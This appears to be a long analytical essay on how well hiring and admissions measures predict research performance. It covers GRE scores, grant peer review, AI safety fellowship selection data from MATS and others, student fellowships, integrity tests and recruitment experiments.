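A programme could avoid the problem by admitting some applicants by lottery. Vanderbilt did something close to this for one measure, the GRE. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme there for students from underrepresented groups. From 2007 to 2011, the programme collected applicants' GRE scores but ignored them, relying mainly on recommendation letters, personal statements and interviews. The students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile.

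Sealy and colleagues analysed the 28 people who completed a PhD. A quantitative score 20 percentile points higher was associated with 15% more papers (95% confidence interval: 5% fewer to 39% more). Their claim that the data can rule out even mild relationships is too strong, because the same interval, extended to the 60-point gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles, runs from 14% fewer papers to 2.7 times as many.

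It is simpler and more informative to compare these students with the 209 whom Vanderbilt admitted in the usual way over the same period. These students published a median of 5.5 papers, and the other 209 published a median of five. Both groups had a median of two first-author papers. Ignoring the GRE did not visibly reduce publications when the committee read the rest of the application closely.

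### How few economics graduates publish much

Even extreme selectivity leaves most differences in research output unexplained. In *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics*, Conley and Onder (2014) studied people who earned doctorates in North America between 1986 and 2000. They measured each person's publications in equivalents of one paper in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. Six years after graduating, the median graduate of the top ten departments had fewer than 0.03 such papers. A department's rank was a surprisingly poor guide to its graduates' success. Conley and Onder estimate that only the top 10–20% of a typical class are likely to build a record good enough for tenure at a medium-level research university (quoted in Niepelt, *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*).

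*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) found a milder version of the same pattern among about 8,000 graduates of eight elite universities. Fewer than 60% ever published in any of 137 widely cited journals, and about 30% published in one of the top six.

Neither study measures the validity of admissions decisions. Many graduates choose jobs in consulting, finance or government, where they have little reason to publish. A predictor can also be useful even if most of the students it favours don't succeed. Suppose 15% of a class will build a strong record, and some measure correlates .30 with research performance. About 30% of the students in the top tenth on that measure will succeed, which is twice the rate for the whole class.

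Angrist and Diederichs provide indirect evidence about whether admissions committees can rank applicants near the cut-off. Total output rose in proportion to class size. If committees could rank these applicants well, larger classes would include more weak students, and average output would fall. Output per graduate has also changed little since 1989, although the programmes have become more selective. But leading journals have limited space, so better students would not necessarily have published more.

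### Why research is hard to predict

The first difficulty in checking hiring choices is delay. In Angrist and Diederichs' data, the share of graduates publishing in a given year peaks about six years after the doctorate. An employer that waits that long may have changed its hiring process, and the people it hired will often have left.

Chance also limits how well any measure can predict the number of papers a student publishes. UNC's students published 1.45 first-author papers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.40. If papers arrive at random, at a rate that differs between students, the variance due to chance equals the mean, so chance accounts for 1.45 of the total variance of 1.96, or 74%. Lasting differences between students, including differences in their supervisors and projects, account for the other 26%. Even a perfect measure of those differences would correlate only .51 with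 the number of papers, and a measure that correlated .40 with those differences would correlate .20 with the number of papers. The 74% is probably too high, because UNC's programmes require at least one first-author paper to graduate, which makes the counts less random. But that rule also hides differences in ability by pushing most students towards one or two papers.

Early luck can also lead to later success. The Scientist's *Study* reports research in which applicants who narrowly missed an early-career grant won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly got one, partly because those who missed out applied less often.

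Supervision matters too, though how much is unclear. Students of prolific economists publish more, but Angrist and Diederichs found much weaker evidence that the advisors cause this. Successful advisors seem to attract students who would have done well anyway. Angrist and Diederichs also cite a study of mathematics departments in Nazi Germany, where doctoral students did worse after the regime expelled their professors. A hirer looking at a good thesis from a famous group can't easily tell how much credit the candidate deserves.

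Published output is an imperfect criterion as well. In the 1966 fellowship data, the number of papers people published correlated only .30 with how often others cited their work. Neither measure reflects catching a colleague's error or abandoning a bad idea early, both of which a research group would value.

### Grant competitions that followed the rejected

Rejected grant applicants usually go on publishing, so their later work can be compared with that of the winners, which is rarely possible in hiring. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008) made this comparison for two programmes of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). One gave fellowships to 130 of 668 postdoctoral applicants, and the other supported 39 of 297 young group leaders. In both, an expert interviewed each applicant before a committee scored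 the applications.

Successful applicants to both EMBO programmes later published 31% more papers than rejected ones. Successful postdocs' papers also received 22% more citations, and successful group leaders' papers received 49% more. If the committees' judgments followed a bell curve, the gap in papers implies a correlation of roughly .2 between those judgments and later output. Because this figure covers everyone who applied, it avoids the range restriction in studies of enrolled students. However, EMBO required applicants to have at least one suitable paper, which had already excluded weaker candidates.

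A correlation of .2 leaves room for many mistakes. Bornmann and colleagues compared applicants on the h-index, the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Among postdocs, 37% of those funded scored no higher than the median rejected applicant, and 48% of those rejected scored at least as high as the median funded one. For group leaders, the figures were 26% and 32%. Bornmann and colleagues suggest that group leaders were easier to judge because they had longer track records. In support of this, the gap in citations between funded and rejected applicants was larger for group leaders than for postdocs, but the gap in number of papers was not.

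EMBO's funded applicants may have done better than those it rejected partly because they had the money. Studies of people just above and below a funding cutoff can isolate this effect, since the two groups are otherwise similar. Non and van Honk found in *Getting off to a flying start?* that a Dutch grant for early-career researchers to work abroad had no significant effect on later papers or citations. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won funding with 623 who narrowly missed it, and found that the near-misses later did better. Weaker scientists dropping out after a rejection could not explain the whole difference. These results make it more plausible that the gap between EMBO's funded and rejected applicants reflects good selection, although its fellowships may have helped more than those grants did.

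Selectors seem to have the most trouble choosing among strong applicants. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Past performance, peer review, and project selection*, found that a Dutch research council distinguished applicants with above-average records from the rest. But within the above-average group, past performance was unrelated to who got a grant, and the best rejected applicants had better records than the people the council funded.

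### Past research as a predictor

Wernimont and Campbell advise looking at an applicant's past work before setting a test. This is easier in research than in most jobs, because the employer can often read that work.

Simply counting research experience does not help much. Miller, Crede and Sotola (2020), in *Should research experience be used for selection into graduate school*, pooled seven samples with 1,094 people and found that earlier research experience correlated .11 with later publication. They are also concerned that relying on it may disadvantage applicants who were poorer, had caring responsibilities or studied where there were few research opportunities.

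Some evidence suggests that past *output* is more useful. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) compares how many papers funded applicants and an equal number of the best rejected applicants published before and after four competitions. In all four, the group that had published more beforehand also published more afterwards. In Dutch psychology, for example, the 119 best rejected applicants had published 9% more than the 119 funded ones, and later published 8% more. These are comparisons between groups, so they do not give the correlation for individuals that a hirer would want.

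Brass and colleagues studied 255 MD-PhD graduates and found that the number of papers from their doctorates, and the standing of the journals, did not help predict whether they would later work in research. Output might still predict how well people do research.

The opinions of people who have watched an applicant work may be more useful than a count. At UNC, recommenders' ratings were the only part of the application related to productivity. Students who later published three or more first-author papers had ratings about three quarters of a standard deviation better than those of students who had only shared credit. The difference in ratings between the most productive students and those with no papers was smaller and not statistically significant, so the study needs to be repeated elsewhere.

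### How far the general validities carry over

The general figures are most trustworthy for research posts that resemble other professional jobs, where a manager sets the problems and can judge the results within months. The measure of performance in these posts is again a supervisor's opinion, which GRE scores predicted well.

The standard validity tables are probably too optimistic for independent research over several years. General reasoning tests correlate about .1 with the number of papers and .2 with citations, and EMBO's committees achieved about .2 using interviews and publication records. Some of the shortfall is due to chance, which lowers a predictor's correlation with results without making it worse at identifying able people. But an employer that cares about results still has to accept that uncertainty. For long-run output, a group would be wise to plan on a validity of .2 to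 .3 for its whole process, well below the .4 to .6 that the tables give for combinations of good methods.

How the methods rank for choosing researchers is also uncertain. None of these studies compared a structured interview or a work-sample test with later research output. UNC's interviews were half-hour conversations after which each professor gave an overall recommendation, so their failure is weak evidence about structured interviews. The best argument for using work samples and structured interviews to choose researchers is still their record in other jobs. AI safety fellowships are well placed to test both methods directly, because they score applicants and then watch them do research for months.

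## How do AI safety fellowships choose applicants, and do their scores predict performance?

An AI safety fellowship pays people to do research under an experienced mentor for a few months. It trains newcomers and also screens them, because the mentor watches each fellow work before anyone offers a longer job. A fellowship lasts about as long as Open Philanthropy's three-month trial, but a fellow who gets no job offer still leaves with a project, often a paper, and a reference for other employers.

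Fellowships also keep better records than most employers. They score hundreds or thousands of applicants, admit a few dozen or more, and then ask mentors to rate the fellows. MATS and the organisers of two small student fellowships have analysed their records in unusual detail.

### What the fellowships offer

The winter 2027 programme of MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) lasts 12 weeks. MATS pays fellows $19,200 and gives them housing, food and $24,000 of computing. Afterwards, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who apply.

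The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. It advertised pay of $3,850 a week for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, and warned that it did not guarantee anyone a full-time job.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a similar programme, Astra, which lasts about five months. The *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* offers $8,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $15,000 a month.

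| Programme | Monthly stipend | Main steps in selection | Outcome the programme reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $6,400, plus housing and food | Reasoning test, coding and research-taste assessments, then mentors' own interviews and work tests | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| Anthropic Fellows | About $16,700 | References, technical assessments, interviews, research discussion | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time |
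| Astra | $8,400 | Coding test and referral check, work tests, interview | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |

Fellowships in AI governance use similar methods. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes a written application and a 20-minute reasoning test, then a paid remote work test, then an interview and reference checks.

### What the placement figures mean

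The programmes report these shares themselves and count different outcomes. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, says 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Anthropic counts only people who joined Anthropic, so its figure is naturally lower.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 46% who replied, 78% were working on alignment. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

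Even an accurate figure would not show what a fellowship caused. People who apply already want to work in AI safety, and mentors choose those with the best prospects, many of whom would have found such jobs anyway. A fairer study would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, as studies of research grants have done. MATS could start with the roughly 63 applicants it put on a waiting list in summer 2026.

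Placement figures are more informative about how strictly a programme screens its own fellows. Anthropic hires a little over a third of its fellows, about the same share as Open Philanthropy hired from its trial. MATS's extension looks much less selective, though fellows who expect to be rejected may not apply.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, describes the selection process and checks how well it worked. It names no author, but it presumably comes from someone working with MATS, because it draws on internal records from five cohorts and recommends changes to the next round.

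About 2,200 people applied. They described their background and chose one or more research tracks, such as empirical research or policy. A language model then screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

Next, a language model scored the remaining applications against a rubric. For the empirical track, research skills counted for 50% of the total, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The model reduced the score for research skills by up to 40% if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' topics.

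MATS forwarded the roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants to its *streams*, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The streams reviewed these applicants and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 people who applied.

The figure of 600 is approximate. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* counts 791 applicants who reached the mentors on the empirical track alone. MATS forwarded some of them despite their lower rubric scores. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked 11% of one group of 118 such applicants, compared with 19% of all 791. A strict cut-off would therefore have excluded some applicants whom mentors wanted.

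### Predicting whom the mentors choose

Most of the May analysis measures how well a score predicts whether at least one stream will rank the applicant. Among all applicants on the empirical track, the rubric score had an AUC of .82. That figure is partly circular, because mentors could not rank people whom MATS had already rejected for low scores. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was .68.

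The research-taste test, which assesses how well applicants judge a possible research project, was about as good as the rubric score at predicting which applicants mentors would rank. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of .63 for the test and .62 for the rubric score among 393 people who took the test. The two scores were barely correlated (.03), so combining them raised the AUC to .67. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top category and 12% of those in its bottom one.

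MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on this test. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top category's 64.4, but mentors ranked only three of them, so the flag seems to have mattered more than the score. It is unclear how many of the 24 had cheated, or how many others used AI without getting caught. MATS forbids applicants to use language models unless a test allows it, but for its Residency, a longer programme for people further along, it permits AI use if applicants disclose it.

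MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tried adding the coding test, earlier involvement in AI safety and a score for views on AI risk to the rubric score, but none of them clearly improved the prediction. Agreement between several weak measures did help predict whether mentors would rank an applicant. In MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?*, mentors ranked 16 of the 24 applicants who were above the median on all five measures, and only 8 of the 91 who were above the median on none.

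These results show that the scores agree with mentors' preferences, which makes them useful for deciding which applications a mentor should read, but not that the mentors chose well. Some of the agreement may also exist because mentors saw some of the scores and were influenced by them.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream that gives selected applicants a five-hour take-home research engineering test that MATS did not design. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of +.05 between the rubric score and results on this test among 87 people, with a 95% confidence interval from −.17 to +.26.

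This is weak evidence against the rubric, although the summary of the pipeline calls it a yellow flag. The 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which narrowed the range of their rubric scores. The take-home test is itself a predictor, not a measure of performance in the fellowship. If both scores predict performance, their lack of overlap is an advantage. The result mainly shows that MATS can't substitute the rubric score for a long engineering test.

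### The coding test

The best-known finding is about CodeSignal's standard coding test, which three earlier cohorts took. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared scores on the test with admission decisions and then with mentors' ratings of the fellows.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | .71 | −.11 | 57 |
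| 8.0 | .70 | −.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | .78 | +.02 | 71 |

Applicants with high scores were much more likely to get in, but among those admitted, high scorers did not get better ratings. The May analysis calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. It treats the agreement among three cohorts as strong evidence.

Each of the three correlations has a margin of error of about ±.25. The pooled correlation is −.09 (95% interval about −.23 to +.05), so a strong positive correlation among admitted fellows is very unlikely. However, MATS has to decide whether to test applicants, and only those it admitted have ratings.

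Simple range restriction explains little of the problem. If scores follow a bell curve, the AUCs for admission imply that fellows' coding scores were roughly 88% to 94% as spread out as those of all applicants. That would lower a correlation of .30 only to about .27.

Compensation for low scores matters much more, because the coding test helped decide who got in, and fellows with poor scores usually had other strengths. The size of the effect depends on how good the rest of the selection was. Think of every applicant as having an overall standing with the selectors, who admit the people at the top. The correlation among those admitted is then

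r' = (r − cvk) / √[(1 − c²k)(1 − v²k)]

Here r is the coding test's validity among all applicants, and v is the validity of the overall standing. c is the correlation between the test and the overall standing, estimated from the AUCs at about .43 on average. k is the share of the variance in overall standing that selection removes, which is about .83 when MATS admits one applicant in ten.

The table estimates r by applying the formula in reverse to the pooled correlation of −.09. The last column instead uses +.05, the top of the interval.

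| Validity of overall standing (v) | Estimated validity of the coding test | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| .00 | −.08 | .05 |
| .30 | .03 | .15 |
| .50 | .10 | .22 |
| .70 | .19 | .29 |

If MATS's selection process had a validity of .50, about that of a good combination of standard methods, the best estimate of the coding test's validity is .10, though it could plausibly be .22. Correcting for unreliable ratings would raise these figures by about a quarter. The test may therefore have been modestly useful, but it is unlikely to have been as good as a typical work sample unless the rest of the selection was excellent.

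The same formula gives the correlation MATS should have expected if it had weighted the test correctly. With the right weight, two applicants with the same overall standing should perform equally well on average, even if one has a better coding score. If v is .50, the correlation among fellows would then be only about +.04. The observed −.09 suggests that MATS gave the test too much weight, but the interval just includes +.04.

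Mentors' ratings of separate qualities also fit the idea of compensation. Coding scores had almost no correlation with ratings of fellows' skill in their field (−.06, −.12 and +.08 in the three cohorts). Their correlations with ratings of how far fellows shared the programme's mission were −.29, −.33 and −.14. The analysis describes all these correlations as small and inconsistent, but the mission figures are negative in every cohort. Perhaps the programme accepted less background in AI safety from good programmers and weaker code from committed applicants. The pattern could also exist among all applicants, which can't be tested with these data.

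The comparison has some smaller problems. The analysis gave anyone caught cheating on the coding test a zero. If MATS also rejected these people for cheating, their zeros inflated the AUC for admission. A standard programming exercise may also have become less relevant as AI agents took over more coding, though the analysis does not test this.

MATS has good reason to give the test less weight, because it strongly influenced admission but had no visible relationship with the ratings. Dropping every test of technical skill would go well beyond the evidence. The winter 2027 process still includes a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for some applicants, and nobody has published data on how well it predicts performance.

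### What the mentors' ratings measure

Mentors' ratings of fellows limit what any analysis can find. Mentors score fellows on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variance in these scores, which implies an average correlation of roughly .5 to .6 between the four.

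The analysis attributes this to the halo effect, though part of it may be real. Either way, an overall rating is a poor test of whether the coding exam predicts coding performance, because a fellow might write excellent code and still get an average rating if the project failed.

Mentors also have different standards. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so most mentors see only one or two fellows and have few others to compare them with. If one mentor gives an 8 for work that another would give a 6, the difference adds noise to every correlation.

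It is also hard to tell from mentors' ratings whether selection has improved. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four cohorts, although MATS changed how it reviewed applications. The analysis infers that the quality of the applicant pool limits selection quality. Mentors may equally have raised their expectations as fellows improved, which would keep the average at about 7 however MATS selected fellows.

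Other measures of success don't match mentors' ratings closely. Reviewers grade a research plan that fellows write during the programme. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at only .23, .11 and .06 in three cohorts, and with later publications at between −.04 and +.08. MATS would need to decide which of these outcomes it cares about before asking which application score predicts success.

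### How much the whole application predicts

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* put all the available information about each fellow into one statistical model per cohort. This included the coding score, education and experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The models explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings. The page's summary says that applications explain under 25%, but the share was higher than that in two of the three cohorts.

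Those figures are too high for a different reason. A model with many predictors and few people always fits some noise. Five useless predictors would explain about 9% of the variance among 57 people by chance, more than the first cohort's model explained. If the models used every feature the page lists, the usual adjustment for this reduces the figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

| Cohort | Fellows | Features listed | Variance explained | After adjustment |
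|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 8% | about 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 12% |

The adjusted figures for the last two cohorts correspond to validities of about .48 and .34 among people who had already passed selection. These are respectable, and validity could be higher among all applicants. But the estimates are rough, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* even gives different sample sizes for the first two models, 37 and 58.

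The reviewers' score for publication record was the most consistent predictor, and was related to both ratings and later publications. This matches evidence from grant competitions that past output is more useful than a count of research experience.

In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation about a third of a point higher, out of ten, than other fellows. Adding this information to the reviewers' scores did not improve the prediction of mentors' ratings. The comparison covers only who the referee was, so it does not measure the value of what referees wrote.

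MATS has since replaced much of the human review with a language model, and it isn't yet clear whether this was an improvement. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used a model to count the skills on past fellows' CVs at three levels of expertise. The counts explained 5% of the variance in ratings in one cohort and 6% in the next, while human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18%. Adjusted for the number of predictors, the counts explained about 1% in both cohorts and the human scores about 12%.

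The analysis includes the caveat that this comparison is unfair to the new system. The summer 2026 rubric gives detailed marks for research, engineering and other skills based on the evidence in CVs, and nobody had scored the earlier applicants this way. Mentors might also have known the human reviewers' scores, which would have given those scores an advantage. Still, simply counting skills on a CV seems a poor substitute for a person's judgment of the work.

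### Two student fellowships

Student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, run discussion courses that they also call fellowships. These are much less demanding than MATS, but their organisers must also ask whether their selection works.

Interviewers for Yale EA's fellowship scored applicants from 1 to 5 on several qualities, added up the scores and admitted about the top 15. Organisers later ranked each cohort by how involved its members had become, from dropping out of the course to becoming president of the group. McCurdy and Woodside report correlations between the rankings by score and by involvement of −.23, .10, .01 and −.07 in four cohorts, in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*.

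A reader pointed out that the study covers only people who scored well enough to be admitted. The organisers replied that they had rejected few applicants in some academic terms. In spring 2019 and spring 2020, for example, they interviewed 22 people each time and admitted most of them, so range restriction was probably modest.

The small samples are a bigger problem. The interval for spring 2019 runs from −.75 to +.50, and the others are nearly as wide. If each cohort had 15 fellows, pooling the four gives a correlation of about −.05, with an interval from −.32 to +.23, which is consistent with the interview being either useless or mildly useful.

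McCurdy and Woodside argued that interviews take a lot of time, so using them should require evidence of some benefit. They had also noticed that some people who barely got in became very involved. Yale had found enough discussion leaders for 30 fellows, so it decided to accept everyone above a basic standard. This was sensible even on weak evidence, because rejecting a promising student would have been worse than offering an extra place. MATS can't do the same when it has 18 applicants for every offer.

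Organisers of a similar course at the London School of Economics (LSE) repeated the exercise and got a more encouraging result. They chose fellows by written application and group interview, and rejected about 60% of applicants. In the interview, four to six applicants discussed an article, estimated an unknown quantity together and debated a difficult trade-off, while a facilitator took notes.

The LSE's total application scores predicted how well fellows contributed to discussions during the course. Fellows who scored one standard deviation higher had discussion ratings 0.72 standard deviations higher on average. Nearly all of this predictive power came from the interview, and the written application added nothing significant. As at Yale, total scores had no relationship with how involved people became in the group.

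The interview best predicted the outcome it most resembled, which is the main argument for work samples. But the LSE's facilitators both conducted the interviews and rated the discussions, which may have inflated the result. The study also covered a single small cohort, so the true relationship is probably weaker than .72.

The LSE organisers found that weighting each part of the application separately raised the variance they could explain from 35% to 69%. With so few people, much of that gain is likely to be noise, so they would need to test the new weights on another cohort before relying on them.

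### A better way to test the tests

Yale's decision to accept everyone it interviewed would also produce better data, because it would show how applicants with low scores perform as fellows. A research fellowship can't admit everyone, but it can get part of the same benefit by choosing some fellows at random. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants for about 120 places. MATS could admit the strongest applicants as usual, then draw lots among those near the cut-off. If the scores hardly distinguish the people in that group, the lottery would do little to weaken the cohort.

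A lottery at the last stage would not undo earlier selection. To learn how well a coding test predicts performance, MATS would also need to give it to all applicants and hide the scores from everyone who makes decisions or rates fellows. Applicants with low coding scores would then not need other strengths to offset them to get in.

The summer 2026 cohort partly addresses this, because the rubric score left out the coding test. The applicants mentors ranked still tended to have higher coding scores (AUC .61), so selection was not fully separate from the test, which was also a new version. Even so, the ratings of these fellows should be more informative than the earlier ratings.

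Better ratings would help as much as better admissions data. A second researcher could grade each fellow's code and final report without knowing the fellow's name, application scores or mentor's opinion. If two people graded the same work, MATS could also measure how much they agree, which it can't do with a single rating from each mentor.

Even a perfectly designed study would need about 194 people, or roughly two MATS cohorts with complete ratings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .20. Fellowships could reach that number sooner if they used the same test and rating form and pooled their results.

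## Can hirers screen for integrity, motivation and commitment to a mission?

When employers say they want people of good character, they usually mean some mix of honesty, hard work and belief in the organisation's mission. An honest researcher reports a result that ruins their paper, a hard-working one reruns a tedious analysis to make sure it's right, and one who believes in the mission would work on the same problems without a manager assigning them. These qualities don't always go together. Someone who cares deeply about AI risk might hide an inconvenient result because the cause seems more important, and an honest, hard-working colleague might have no interest in the cause.

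Psychologists have tested questionnaires meant to measure honesty and effort on many thousands of workers. There is much less evidence on shared aims, and most of it is indirect.

### Two kinds of integrity test

An *overt* integrity test contains direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether an employer should dismiss someone for taking home office supplies. Some also include questions about the applicant's own past thefts. A *personality-based* test is disguised as a set of questions about traits such as reliability and sociability, and its publishers intend it to predict a wider range of trouble, including absence, drug use and violence. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, suspected that the personality-based tests all measure roughly the same trait, conscientiousness. If so, a good score may show that someone is careful and dependable, but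 not necessarily honest.

Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers of the 43 integrity tests known to be in use in the United States and collected 665 correlations from them and from published research. Overt and personality-based tests predicted job performance about equally well (.33 and .35). The average validity was .41 in the studies most like real hiring, which tested applicants and later collected supervisors' ratings (23 correlations, 6,674 people). The published version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), gives the same figure, which Schmidt and Hunter used in their 1998 table.

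### The argument over publishers' data

Much of this evidence came from companies that sell the tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the analysis with 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test, and their estimates were much lower. The table compares the two analyses. Only the first column includes a correction for range restriction, but this explains little of the gap, since a similar correction raised the .15 for job performance only to .18.

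| What the test predicts | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .34 | .15 |
| Misconduct at work, all measures | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct that people admit to | .58 | .42 |
| Misconduct in records or reported by others | .32 | .15 (records), .11 (others' reports) |

Integrity tests had an average validity of .27 for job performance in studies by test publishers, against .12 in studies by other researchers. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt replied that this gap doesn't prove bias, because the two groups' studies may differ in other ways. They also objected that the new analysis covered only part of the available data and included some scales that were not integrity tests. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), Harris,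 Jones and colleagues objected, among other things, that the analysis left out whole types of research, such as laboratory studies and studies that tracked misconduct over time.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the types of study they excluded gave implausibly high figures. For example, studies that compared integrity tests with lie detector results produced corrected validities as high as .80.

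Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to reconcile two meta-analyses of integrity tests by comparing only studies that followed applicants over time and didn't rely on self-reports. The two analyses still disagreed. Neither had documented all its correlations, so Sackett and Schmitt could not find out why.

Sackett and colleagues reached their 2022 estimate of .31 by adjusting the older estimate to .44 and averaging it with .18 from the newer one. This does not resolve the dispute, because if only one analysis is right, the true figure is near .44 or near .18, not .31. A cautious employer should plan on .18.

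There is little direct evidence about jobs like research. Ones and colleagues expected integrity tests to work less well in complex jobs, where people may be better at hiding dishonesty. They found a validity of .46 in those jobs, but based on only 754 people.

Both analyses also found that the tests predict admitted misconduct much better than recorded misconduct. Someone who admits to bad behaviour on a test will probably admit to it on a survey too, which inflates the correlation with admitted misconduct. But employers don't catch all misconduct, which lowers the correlation with what they record. The true relationship is probably somewhere in between.

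Even a fairly accurate test is a poor defence against rare, serious misconduct such as inventing data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants would commit such misconduct if hired, and the test correlates .32 with the tendency to do it. If the employer rejects the 100 applicants with the worst scores, it turns away about six of the 20 and about 94 people who would have behaved well. With a correlation of .15, it turns away only three or four of the 20. Shared code, saved raw data and colleagues who rerun each other's analyses will protect a research group better.

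### Faking

Applicants can usually guess which answers an employer wants. Faking does harm when some applicants do it more than others, because that can change their ranking. If they all inflated their scores by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

Suppose a questionnaire has a validity of .31 when everyone answers honestly. Then a fifth of applicants, no better or worse than the rest, fake their answers and raise their scores by 1.5 standard deviations. Validity falls only to .27, so a psychologist checking the test might see nothing wrong. But the fakers take five out of every six places in the top 5% of scores, and the expected performance of everyone in that top 5% falls from 0.64 to 0.49 standard deviations above average. The result could be worse on an integrity test, because the people who gain are willing to lie to get a job.

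Ones and colleagues checked for faking by comparing applicants, who have a reason to fake, with employees, who have less. In studies that collected performance ratings later, the tests predicted ratings better for applicants (a correlation of .41) than for employees (.26). This is evidence that faking doesn't ruin the tests overall, but as the example shows, an average correlation can hide a problem among the top scorers. The data are also more than 30 years old, and chatbots can now fake personality questionnaires better than students can.

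Hirers can more safely use these questionnaires to reject the lowest scorers than to choose the highest. Open approval of cheating is a warning sign, but an applicant with a perfect score may only have worked out which answers the hirer wants.

### References and background checks

References are harder to fake, because someone else supplies the information. The old validity figure for references is for predicting overall performance, though, so it doesn't show how well referees identify dishonesty. Applicants also choose their own referees, but an employer can ask to speak to a particular co-author or former manager.

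A background check can find only what somebody detected and recorded, so for most research jobs a criminal record check is likely to find nothing, whether or not the applicant is trustworthy. Hirers can learn more by confirming that the applicant's degrees and jobs are real, asking co-authors who did what, and trying to reproduce a result from the applicant's published code.

### Measuring willingness to work hard

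Conscientiousness questionnaires are the usual measure of diligence. Their average validity is only .21, but Sackett and colleagues give .25 for versions that ask how people behave at work instead of in general. There is also little sign that the validity of the work-specific versions varies between settings, so they seem more dependable.

An employer can also influence motivation earlier, through its job advertisement. Many charities and public agencies worry that advertising good pay or career prospects will attract people who care less about the work. Three field experiments tested this by randomly varying what potential applicants saw.

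### Zambia: a career or a chance to serve

In 2010, the Zambian government began recruiting health workers for remote villages. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). One poster included the words "gain skills and boost your career", and the other included "Want to serve your community?"

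The career poster attracted applicants whose exam results were about a sixth of a standard deviation better, and more of them hoped for promotion. They scored slightly lower on *prosociality*, or concern for others, but the difference was not statistically significant, and among the applicants with the best exam results it was about zero. Ashraf and colleagues measured prosociality by asking whether applicants planned to stay in the community and how closely they identified with it.

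Local panels then chose from about five interviewed applicants per post, giving most weight to exam results. Average prosociality among the people selected was the same under both posters (2.55). They all trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences between the two groups should come from who had applied, not from what they had been promised.

Over 18 months, health workers recruited with the career poster made 29% more household visits. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. They reported working about the same hours as the others, so they seem to have been more efficient, not just keener.

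The traits that best predicted visits explained 44% of the gap in performance, so most of the benefit came from qualities that Ashraf and colleagues had not measured. A well-chosen advertisement can therefore attract people whom an employer could not have identified with a test.

### Uganda: higher advertised earnings

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno 2019) found the opposite in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting part-time health promoters, who visit households and sell health products for a small profit. Their earnings varied widely, and each of 4,863 women saw a leaflet giving one of three figures for monthly earnings: up to $59, up to $9, or at least $2. J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers, summarizes the main results in *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

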